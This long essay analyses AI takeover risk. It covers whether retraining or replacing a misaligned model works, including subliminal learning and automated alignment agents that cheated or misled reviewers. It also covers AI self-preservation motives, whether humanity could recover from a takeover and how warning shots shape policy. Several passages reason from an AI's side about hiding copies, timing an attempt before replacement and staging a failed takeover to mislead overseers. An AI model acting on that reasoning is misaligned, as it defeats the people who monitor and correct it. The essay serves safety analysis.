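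When a model can recognise tests, both good and bad results are harder to interpret. A fall in covert actions could mean that the training worked, or that the model had become better at noticing tests. To tell which, researchers would need to check whether the fall persists when the model has no reason to suspect a test, and that becomes harder to arrange as models improve. A developer cannot learn much by repeating the test that first caught the model, because that is the test the model has most reason to recognise.

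### What a successor inherits

If a developer cannot tell whether retraining has removed an aim, it can withdraw the model and train another. This might help if the aim arose by chance during training, but a reward that favours cheating will still favour it when the next model is trained.

The o3 results suggest that some faults are of the second kind. Concern for the grader's opinion rose during training because guessing what the grader wants is useful in many different tasks. A successor trained for as long on similar tasks would probably develop the same tendency. This is a guess, since Højmark and colleagues studied versions from only one training run. But they expect the tendency to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning.

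A developer can also pass a fault to the successor more directly. If it builds the successor by training the withdrawn model further, the outcome again depends on what retraining removes. It may instead train the successor on text the withdrawn model wrote. The obvious precaution is then to remove any text that shows the fault.

In 2025 researchers found that this precaution can fail. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their experiment. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, ask it to continue sequences of numbers, and train a "student" model on those numbers. The student becomes more likely to name a cat as its favourite animal, although the numbers never mentioned one. This effect, called subliminal learning, is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

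Successive models sometimes meet that condition, so a misaligned model might pass its aim to its successor through data that looked harmless. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that hidden triggers and some abilities, as well as simple preferences, can pass between models this way. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student may also pick up traits related to the teacher's rather than the same trait. A developer that checked a successor only for the old model's fault could therefore miss a related one.

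Other evidence suggests that the channel is weak. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested it in openly available models. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size, and it vanished when the researchers trained all of the model's weights.

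The transfer also depended on whether the student model was given the same background instructions as in training. In one case, the student of a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned them in 50 per cent of its answers with those instructions and 13 per cent with none, compared with about 9 per cent for the original model. So even when the trait passed across, removing the instructions removed most of it.

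Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. This is reassuring, although the original experiments also found the effect in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, whose methods the company does not disclose. Passing on a favourite animal is also very different from passing on a long-range aim, and it is not even clear that the student acquires a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the usual experiments cannot distinguish a student that likes owls from one that is merely primed to mention them. An AI that relied on subliminal learning to preserve its aims would be taking a considerable risk.

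### Training a better successor

A successor might instead be better than the model it replaces, because its developer knows what went wrong. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI systems could do much of the work of fixing such failures. Each automated researcher, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, looked at the score and tried again.

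The agents worked on ten known faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy. For each fault, they could see their scores on three to five tests, while the researchers kept another test hidden. On all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's score on the hidden test. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when models were trained to do well on just one test, the improvements did not carry over. This supports the idea that variety in training makes real correction more likely than a narrow patch.

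In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent for alignment on an automated auditor that simulates long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had therefore brought a stronger model close to the standard that Anthropic reached with far more effort, at least on these ten faults.

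That is encouraging for people who hope that each generation of AI can help align the next. But people already know how to measure these faults, while a schemer's aim may not appear on any test, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap is important because, in the o3 results, the concern with graders grew during that kind of training.

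Monitors also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems that do alignment research could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, even if they don't sabotage the work. A developer can hold back a successor it knows is misaligned, but if it wrongly believes the successor is aligned, it will release it. Everyone will then feel safer because the old model has been withdrawn, even though they are not.

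### What the AI loses when its developer replaces it

If the problem recurs in a later model, the withdrawn AI may or may not benefit, depending on whether it cares about its own survival, a goal regardless of who pursues it, or only its current task.

The sales assistant built by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues is a useful example because it wrote out its reasoning. In one case it wrote that a charity needed only the free plan, but that a reviewer might take it out of service for saying so. The reason it gave for avoiding this was that future customers would get no help, not that it feared ending, and it weighed their loss against the harm of overcharging the charity. The researchers had trained it to value its own operation only as a means to helping people.

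By that logic, it has no reason to resist being replaced by a successor that would help customers just as well, a possibility its reasoning left out. It would have reason to resist a successor that always pushed the paid plan, even one built from its own weights. For an AI like this, retraining can be worse than deletion, because deletion only stops it from pursuing its aim, while retraining could make the same model work against that aim.

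An AI that cares about its aim would therefore want to know whether its successor will share it, but it would have trouble finding out, and developers' experiments suggest that it should not be confident. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that different rounds of fine-tuning can misalign models in different ways. When Dubiński and colleagues trained several models on the same Hitler data and varied only the random starting conditions, one harmless-looking prompt brought the persona back 90 per cent of the time in some models and never in others. Successive models in a lineage can therefore all be misaligned while having little in common.

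An AI that cannot count on its successors sharing its goals has less to lose from a decisive human response, which strengthens the case for trying now rather than waiting. It also has less reason to sacrifice itself for later models, as Bostrom imagined an AI doing by failing on purpose to reassure its engineers.

An AI that cares only about its present task loses nothing if it is replaced next month, so the threat of replacement would not deter it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been closer to this type, since they were trying to get a good score on a test. Alexander points out that they had already been through ordinary alignment training, including training against deception. An AI of this kind doesn't plan for its successors, but they may still do the same thing if they face similar tasks and rewards.

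An AI that values its own existence has more to fear from replacement. Developers can reduce that fear by keeping its weights rather than permanently deleting them, so that they can run the model again. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

Storage does little for a model beyond preserving it. A file on a disk cannot pursue an aim, and its developer decides whether it ever runs again. Preservation is useful to an AI that wants to change the world only to the extent that it might help achieve that aim later, and it is of no use to an AI that cares only about its present task.

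A promise to preserve the AI's weights may not deter an early takeover attempt either. If the developer keeps the weights whatever the AI does, the AI gets the same benefit after a failed attempt as after years of good behaviour. The promise would directly discourage an attempt only if the developer withdrew it after a failure. But an AI that wanted only to go on existing would already have much of what it wanted, so it would have less to gain from a takeover.

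People have their own reason to keep the weights of a model they have caught. If researchers develop a better test years later, they can run it on the old model, its retrained version and its successor, and look for the same aim in all three. They would have to guard the weights, because a thief would have the misaligned model as it was before anyone tried to correct it.

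## Whether humanity could recover after losing control

An AI that loses a round usually leaves behind something that makes another attempt possible, even if it is only the knowledge of how to build another AI. Humanity is the more fragile side only if people could not try again after losing control. Writers on AI risk often assume they could not, partly because their usual term for the worst outcome, "existential catastrophe", means something permanent by definition.

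### What the definitions settle

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A disaster is "endurable" if people recover from it or learn to live with its effects, and "terminal" if it kills or permanently cripples them. He defined an existential risk, which is both global and terminal, as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

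Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three forms this could take: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia from which they never escape.

Calling a takeover an existential catastrophe does not show that it would be permanent. Someone first has to show that people could not reverse it, and that depends on facts about power stations, weapons and computers, not on how the term is defined.

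Even after a takeover, people might not know whether humanity could recover. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with AI's help and seems highly likely to rule forever. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, observers soon after the takeover could not be certain that one had happened, because the regime might still fall. Greaves also considers a definition based on how much an event lowers the expected value of humanity's future. By that definition, the takeover could count as a catastrophe immediately, even though people might still recover.

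Even if humanity permanently lost the contest for control, the outcome might not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves notes that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if other intelligent, sentient beings replaced humans as the dominant species.

### Why a loss might be final

Unlike a flood, an AI that had taken over would have a strong reason to stop people from recovering. It would still be there, and any attempt to regain control would threaten its goals. Developers have a similar reason to retrain a model they have caught misbehaving.

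Copies would make the AI hard to remove. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an escaped AI might find refuge in a rogue state's data centre, or work out how to run smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. People would have to stop every running copy and find every stored one, since anyone could start a stored copy again. They would therefore need to clear the AI from the computers it was already on and keep lasting control over all computers that could run it.

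Humanity's chances of recovery would also shrink over time. Human dictators grow old, and their deaths often give their subjects a chance to regain power. An AI need not age, and it could use the time to remove its weaknesses, for example by building power stations that no human operates.

How fast an AI consolidated its control could matter more than how strong it was at the start. If people had a constant 2 per cent chance of regaining control each year, they would have about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding within a century. If the chance were 10 per cent in the first year but halved every year after that, their chance of ever succeeding would be only about 19 per cent, with more than half of it in the first year. These numbers are only illustrations, but a takeover could become nearly final in this way even if the AI began with serious weaknesses.

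### What an AI might still need from people

Today's AI systems run in data centres that people build, power and repair. Computer chips fail, and making new ones requires specialised machines, very pure chemicals and experienced engineers. An AI that seized power before robots could do all this work would have to keep many people alive and willing to work for it.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) supposes that an AI dangerous enough to justify extreme measures might be able to survive and function without human maintainers. An AI that plans ahead has a reason to wait until it can do so before trying to take control. But one that expects its developer to replace it soon may not have time to wait, and people would have a better chance of recovering if it acted early.

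Workers could exploit the AI's dependence on them only if they knew who they were working for and could refuse together, but an AI might run an ordinary-looking company and pay its engineers well. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that companies are reluctant to turn off data centres that earn them money.

A long blackout could do terrible harm to the billions of people who now rely on electricity for water, food and medicine before it stopped an AI that had its own generators. Electricity may therefore be a less clear weakness for an AI than it looks, even though computers cannot run without it and people lived without it for most of history.

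Rivalry among AI systems might help people recover. Two AIs fighting over the same power stations might each offer people something in return for their support. But people would benefit only while they had something the AIs wanted. Without it, they would be caught in the fighting with nothing to bargain with.

An AI might also succeed only partly. It could hold one region, or wreck the networks of several countries, while other governments kept their armies and factories. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Among other things, they needed to identify the attacker correctly so that they could shape the international response. A government that wrongly blamed a rival country could start a war between states that should have been helping each other.

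In the simple model of repeated rounds, each round has a 1 per cent chance of takeover and a 4 per cent chance of a decisive response, so the chance of eventual takeover is 20 per cent if recovery is impossible. If people can undo half of all takeovers and then return to the same contest, the chance of a permanent loss falls to about 11 per cent.

Recovery helps much less if people rarely respond decisively. When the chance of a decisive response is only 0.1 per cent, undoing half of all takeovers reduces the chance of a permanent loss from about 91 to 83 per cent, because people who regain control soon face another attempt. The chance of a permanent loss would fall to about 45 per cent if people who regained control always stopped anyone from building such an AI again.

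### How people recovered from plague, war and occupation

Bostrom lists the world wars, the Black Death, smallpox and AIDS among the disasters that have not determined the long-term fate of our species. Plague is the least useful of these for judging whether humanity could recover from losing control to AI, because it leaves the survivors their fields, tools and books, and a bacterium cannot plan against them as an AI could.

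War is a closer comparison for losing control to AI, because it involves a thinking opponent. But Germany and Japan recovered after 1945 partly because the victors wanted them as allies, and an AI might have no such use for people.

The closest precedent for humanity losing control is occupation. An occupied people loses control of its government but survives, and many occupied peoples have won control back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why even tyrants have depended on the people they ruled. A totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders or support a coup. It also needs workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need led autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped both countries become democracies after two generations.

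The comparison with human rulers fails once machines can replace soldiers, officials and workers, because a ruler that no longer needed people would have little to fear from a strike or a mutiny. Allied armies freed much of occupied Europe in the Second World War, but if AI systems controlled the whole world, no free country would be left to send an army.

Conquered peoples have not always recovered. Bostrom points out that genocide destroyed several Native American nations. Kulveit and colleagues write that many surviving Indigenous cultures in North America now make more elaborate traditional art and share their knowledge more widely, yet have little influence within the states around them. Humanity could recover in a similar way under AI rule, with a thriving culture but no power to direct its future.

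### What RAND found about fighting back

People might need a weapon with global reach to defeat an AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer examined three options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He assumed the AI posed an imminent and catastrophic threat but the US government could still act. People who had already lost control would probably find each option harder to use.

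One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large computing centres may be especially well shielded.

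A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that 50 to 100 explosions would cover an area the size of the mainland United States, and about 150 would cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody can know how much equipment these explosions would disable without setting one off.

The pulses could also wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to keep fighting, while an AI with shielded robots or backups might recover. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the pulses are a viable option.

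The US government could also try to shut down the internet so that the AI could not spread or coordinate its copies. The largest network operators could stop telling other networks how to reach them, but the government would have to control nearly all of these operators at once, and many are abroad. Shutting down the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, might be easier. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

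Even without the root servers, locally stored copies of the directory would keep most websites reachable for about a day. Vermeer observes that website names exist for the convenience of humans. The AI might not need the directory, because it could use the numerical addresses directly.

Crews could also cut connections at the exchange points where networks meet. The world has more than 1,000 of these, along with over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

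None of these shutdowns would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. People would still have to do that, and organise the work without the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer, using up the processing power the rogue AI needed, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. The hunter might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI had to find computing power on machines it had broken into. But a hunter independent enough to win might also escape human control. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, though they remain highly speculative.

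He concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes preventing such a crisis even more important. This supports the view that a loss would be final, but only for actions that one country could take suddenly and on a global scale. He did not assess cutting power to particular data centres, which would probably be a better choice if people knew where the AI was running. He also expects governments to have more options if they plan together before a crisis.

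Another RAND paper, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, is more optimistic about designing practical safeguards to protect US infrastructure from attacks by a superintelligence. Such safeguards might prevent a takeover or, if one still happened, preserve some of the equipment people would need to recover.

### Emergency shutdown in 2026

Regaining control would be much easier if people could stop an AI before it spread. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments better protect model weights, which would make it harder for an AI to run elsewhere.

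Even an AI that stays in its developer's data centres may be hard to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) reports that there is no single off switch, because powerful AI systems run on many computers at once. OpenAI changed its emergency response after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

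That is a judgement made with hindsight about an attack the company has studied. Anthropic's tests suggest how much a monitor might miss. In a report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, the company described testing its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks. Over ten trials, there were 20 attacks that the monitoring never caught and only eight that it caught every time. Axios reports that the research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which now have fixes.

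In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested making AI chips that work only with a valid licence. This might still help after an AI had escaped. If people withheld the licences, the chips would stop working wherever they were, so nobody would have to find the AI first.

An AI could try to break this mechanism or take control of whoever issued the licences, and older chips without the mechanism would keep running. The think tank says today's versions would need better protection against sophisticated attacks, and that countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge AI chips. They would have to do this before the takeover.

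### Why the point of no return may pass unnoticed

The point of no return is the moment after which nothing people do could keep or restore their control. It can come long before a visible defeat. If an AI has hidden enough copies of itself to survive any human response, people have already passed that point, even if the copies do nothing for a year. A warning shot after that would alert people to the danger too late for them to remove it.

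People could also pass this point without any AI attempting anything. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Workers in the United States have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries whose governments are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

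Humanity could lose control without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country may automate its army because it fears a rival will do so first. The obvious remedies can create new problems. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

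Life might even improve for a while. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise as AI takes over some tasks, until shortly before they collapse. The collapse comes before AI has taken over all tasks.

People might end up comfortable but without influence, or they might struggle to meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. By then, AI-run security forces might be able to predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call this loss of control "effectively irreversible", even though it happens without a round that either side wins or loses.

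Officials might not notice that they had lost control until they tried to change course. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop in which people sense what is going on, decide what to do and intervene. A government could keep its elections and ministries, and the loop would appear to work, while AI systems gathered its information, drafted its options and carried out its orders.

The process could still stop before the point of no return. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a chip shortage or a political backlash might interrupt that progress while governments still needed their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking signs such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, but they write that nobody has a concrete and plausible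 plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

A misaligned AI would risk nothing while people gradually lost control, because it would not have to make an attempt that could fail. It might also find a later attempt much easier. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. That event could be a kind of takeover attempt that people had survived before. An AI that seized a country's data centres today would still need human technicians, who could walk out. If robots had replaced the technicians by the time another AI tried the same thing, people would have lost that way of recovering without losing a round.

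## Whether people act decisively on a warning shot

In the simple model of repeated rounds, h is the chance that people respond decisively in any one round. Before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real systems, writers had few AI incidents to judge h by, so they based their arguments mostly on other kinds of disaster.

The hopeful view is that a visible failure lets governments pass measures that previously lacked political support. Governments rarely restrict a profitable technology because of a harm that has not happened yet. After a failure, a minister who wants to pause the training of stronger models or make outside inspections compulsory can point to something her colleagues have all seen, instead of asking them to trust a forecast. Political scientists call such a shock a focusing event.

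Some developers reasoned similarly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote before the break-ins that much stronger action might one day be justified, depending on better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Companies could also respond to a failure without waiting for a law. For instance, they could delay a release, which might give safety researchers more time.

### What governments did after COVID

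In 2022 Soares argued that governments had already failed to act on a warning shot, the COVID pandemic. The pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and scientists could not rule out that it began with a laboratory leak. Yet governments kept funding gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen, for example to make it spread more easily, in order to predict how it might evolve or to design vaccines.

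Soares thought this research should have been easy to stop. Few scientists do the riskiest work, public money often pays for it, and no large industry depends on it. AI companies, by contrast, have enormous sums at stake, and the danger from AI is harder to explain. If governments could not agree to stop the research after a catastrophe, he saw little reason to expect them to agree on AI after only a warning.

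Critics replied that COVID is only one case and that governments have handled other threats well. Before 2000, governments and many companies fixed the Y2K problem, repairing software that stored years as two digits and might have failed when the century changed. Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, which began in 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet states. A government can also handle a hard problem well and bungle an easier one, since different officials work on them under different pressures.

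These examples are only partly reassuring, because neither required anyone to give up a profitable technology. A company that ignored Y2K risked its own records, and the former Soviet states received help in return for cooperating. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that governments had less reason to keep building more powerful nuclear weapons, because such weapons do not produce increasing wealth up to some unknown strength at which they destroy the world. He allowed that AI might be easier to control if only a few factories could make the necessary chips.

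A reader asked Soares in 2022 whether he would become more hopeful if governments restricted gain-of-function research within a year. The US government did not write stricter oversight rules until 2024, and they did not take effect as planned. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, they were due to begin on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace them within 120 days.

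The replacement came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society, for example by helping a pathogen spread, resist treatment or infect new hosts. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, calls this the first explicit prohibition.

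People who wanted reform have made progress since 2022, when Soares wrote that they had achieved "approximately nothing". But the policy is not a decisive response, because it does not reach every laboratory. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would need a new law. It only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight, and it can only encourage other countries to stop.

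The restriction may not last either. In the order that led to the policy, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), Trump blamed the Biden administration for allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. A later president from the other party could reverse a measure so closely tied to a partisan dispute. The US government paused funding for some of this research in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017.

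Scientists also dispute whether the policy targets the right research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, told reporters that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

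The precedent therefore supports a weaker version of Soares's doubt. The US government did act, but it took more than six years and left gaps. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-3 when the pandemic began, so an equally slow response to an AI warning shot might come several generations of models too late.

### When a near miss reassures people

Even a slow response requires people to agree that they have had a warning, and the writer Gwern Branwen doubts that they will. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, he calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Two people can watch the same AI misbehave and disagree about whether it is a sign of disaster or a bug that its developer can easily fix.

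Branwen's example is Sydney, the Bing persona that threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, so many people found it funny, and they shared jokes and songs about it while Microsoft adjusted the software. He compares this to a small child who coldly threatens to kill you. Adults laugh because the child is weak and will almost certainly grow up to be decent, but they have no such assurance about an AI.

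Near misses can even make people bolder. During the Cold War, commanders several times came close to ordering a nuclear attack. Some people conclude that the world was lucky, and others that the danger was exaggerated, since no attack followed. Engineers call the second reaction the normalisation of deviance. For example, workers at a steel plant come to treat a small fault as normal because it hasn't caused an explosion. After an explosion, investigators find a long list of warnings that people had learned to ignore.

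Branwen also thinks that demanding a warning shot before worrying is circular. People who do this promise to believe in the danger once an event convinces them, but they don't say what that event would be.

People can avoid this circularity by naming in advance the event that would count as a warning shot. A company might announce that it would stop training if one of its models copied itself to an outside server. It could still break its word, but it would find it harder to claim afterwards that the event meant nothing. Branwen's argument also applies best to harmless incidents, since he would call an event that hurt people a disaster rather than a warning shot. A failed takeover might kill thousands of people, and nobody would treat that as harmless.

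Some failures can be useful even if the public doesn't react. One commentator argues that accidents matter mainly because engineers can examine a real failure in detail, as they do after an air crash. This would help AI developers only if they could find the cause, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they could. AI also lacks the near-universal agreement on the need for safety that aviation already has.

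### Blaming the wrong cause

Even a disaster that frightens everyone may not turn them against more powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect only weak systems to cause visible disasters, and they write in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that companies could blame such a disaster on the AI's weakness. If someone tricked a chatbot into helping with an attack, its developer might say that the chatbot was too stupid to notice and that a smarter one would have refused.

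The true cause might also take a long time to emerge. One American campaigner for a pause in AI development imagines an AI that manages intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it has decided this would minimise costs and suffering. The first hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators trace the deaths to the AI, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

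Yudkowsky and Soares think people had already ignored many warning signs by August 2025. In laboratory tests, models had cheated, pretended to share their developers' aims and tried to escape. Most of these attempts were rare and took place in artificial situations, which gave developers an easy reason to dismiss them. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that each later attempt will be slightly more competent but slightly less newsworthy.

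They supply a counterexample themselves. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States also overthrew the government of Iraq afterwards. Some American officials already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Politicians who already feared superintelligence might similarly use a minor disaster caused by a weak AI to ban the development of stronger ones.

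Blaming the wrong cause can therefore lead to a stronger response or a weaker one. But a government in that frame of mind could just as easily do something useless or harmful. AI companies and military planners will have proposals ready too, and some will want to build stronger AI faster.

### A failure staged to mislead

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen gave two examples of how a capable AI might fail on purpose, which Bostrom had also imagined. In one, people stop an attempted takeover and then test the same model with and without a certain instruction in its prompt. The model tries again only when the instruction is missing, so they conclude that the instruction prevents takeovers and rely on it while they make the model stronger. If the AI planned this, it has misled them into trusting a safeguard that doesn't work.

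Lermen also imagines an AI that already has copies running on other servers when it stages a clumsy takeover. Frightened governments halt training at other companies, which gives the hidden copies more time to prepare and fewer rivals. He contrasts such an AI with a falling apple, which physicists can learn from because it does not understand the experiment or know what they will conclude from it.

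Staging a failure would be a gamble for the AI. Suppose it has a 27 per cent chance of eventually taking over if it waits, and a 40 per cent chance if a staged failure fools people. If a decisive response would leave it with no chance at all, staging the failure is worthwhile only when the probability of that response is below about one in three. The AI would have to predict how frightened people would be, and a failure dramatic enough to mislead them might also provoke the decisive response.

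People could also be careful about which lessons they draw. A staged takeover attempt is still real evidence that the AI is willing to deceive them, but they cannot safely conclude from it that a particular safeguard works. Engineers would avoid the trap in Lermen's first example if they required more than the model's good behavior under a safeguard before trusting that safeguard.

The trap in his other example is harder to avoid, because many people worried about AI would want to halt training. They would need to search for hidden copies at the same time, and Vermeer's findings suggest that the copies could be very hard to remove.

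### Three Mile Island and Sputnik

People who hope that a frightening accident could stop a technology can point to nuclear power. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, and researchers have not clearly linked any deaths to the accident. Even so, US regulators did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012.

Orders for reactors had peaked in 1973, and power companies had been cancelling them for years before the accident because building costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The accident gave them another reason to cancel. AI companies in 2026, by contrast, had strong commercial reasons to expand.

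Nuclear power kept growing after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. American companies finished many of the reactors they had already begun, and the number operating in the United States rose from about 70 that year to more than 110 in 1990. France brought about 40 into service during the 1980s. If one country stopped approving new AI models but let existing projects continue, and other countries carried on, the halt in approvals might barely affect a misaligned AI.

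A shock can also speed up what people should fear. On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. One American admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". Most Americans already knew vaguely about Soviet bombs and a long-range missile test that August, but the satellite made them imagine nuclear warheads overhead.

Less than a year after Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into education. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, was three times what it had been before Sputnik. The engineer Vannevar Bush had proposed such a foundation after the Second World War with an initial budget of $33.5 million, but it received only $3.5 million in its first full year. Sputnik gave supporters of federal research a chance to get much more of the funding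 they already wanted.

The response to Sputnik was fast and forceful, but it made the race more intense. An AI warning shot could have the same effect. Suppose a Chinese company briefly lost control of a powerful model. American officials might conclude that such models are too dangerous to build, or that China is ahead and they have to catch up. The second conclusion would probably raise p, the chance of takeover in each round.

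| | COVID-19 | Three Mile Island | Sputnik |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people saw | A pandemic that killed millions | A damaged reactor, with no clear deaths | A Soviet satellite overhead |
| Whether they agreed on the cause | No, its origin is still disputed | Yes | Yes |
| What many wanted afterwards | Different things, often along party lines | Fewer reactors | More American science and technology |
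| Who could act quickly | Agencies that fund research | A regulator that could withhold approval | Congress, which could raise existing budgets |
| Main result | A US ban on federal funding, six years later | No new US reactor approved until 2012 | A faster race |

### What a warning needs to change policy

A framework posted on the forum LessWrong lists eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action. The event has to be likely enough to happen, and early enough for people to respond. It should be visceral, sudden and unexpected, so that people notice it and rethink what they believe. They have to attribute it to AI and become hostile to further AI development rather than enthusiastic about it. Someone also has to have a suitable policy ready.

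An attack can be visceral because it disrupts people's own lives, even if it isn't deadly or technically impressive. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved. By contrast, a 2015 cyberattack that cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours made little lasting impression outside the security world.

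A series of smaller steps may prompt less action than one shock. Ukraine has used robots to capture Russian positions without sending in infantry, which would once have looked like science fiction. Most news coverage has treated this as an arms industry development, because drones and ground robots had been improving for years. People could similarly get used to AI agents misbehaving.

The precedents suggest that agreement about the cause matters more than the number of deaths. COVID killed millions, but people still argue about where it came from. Nobody doubted that the Three Mile Island accident happened inside a reactor. An AI-assisted pandemic, however terrible, might therefore be a poor warning shot, because investigators might never establish that the attacker had used AI.

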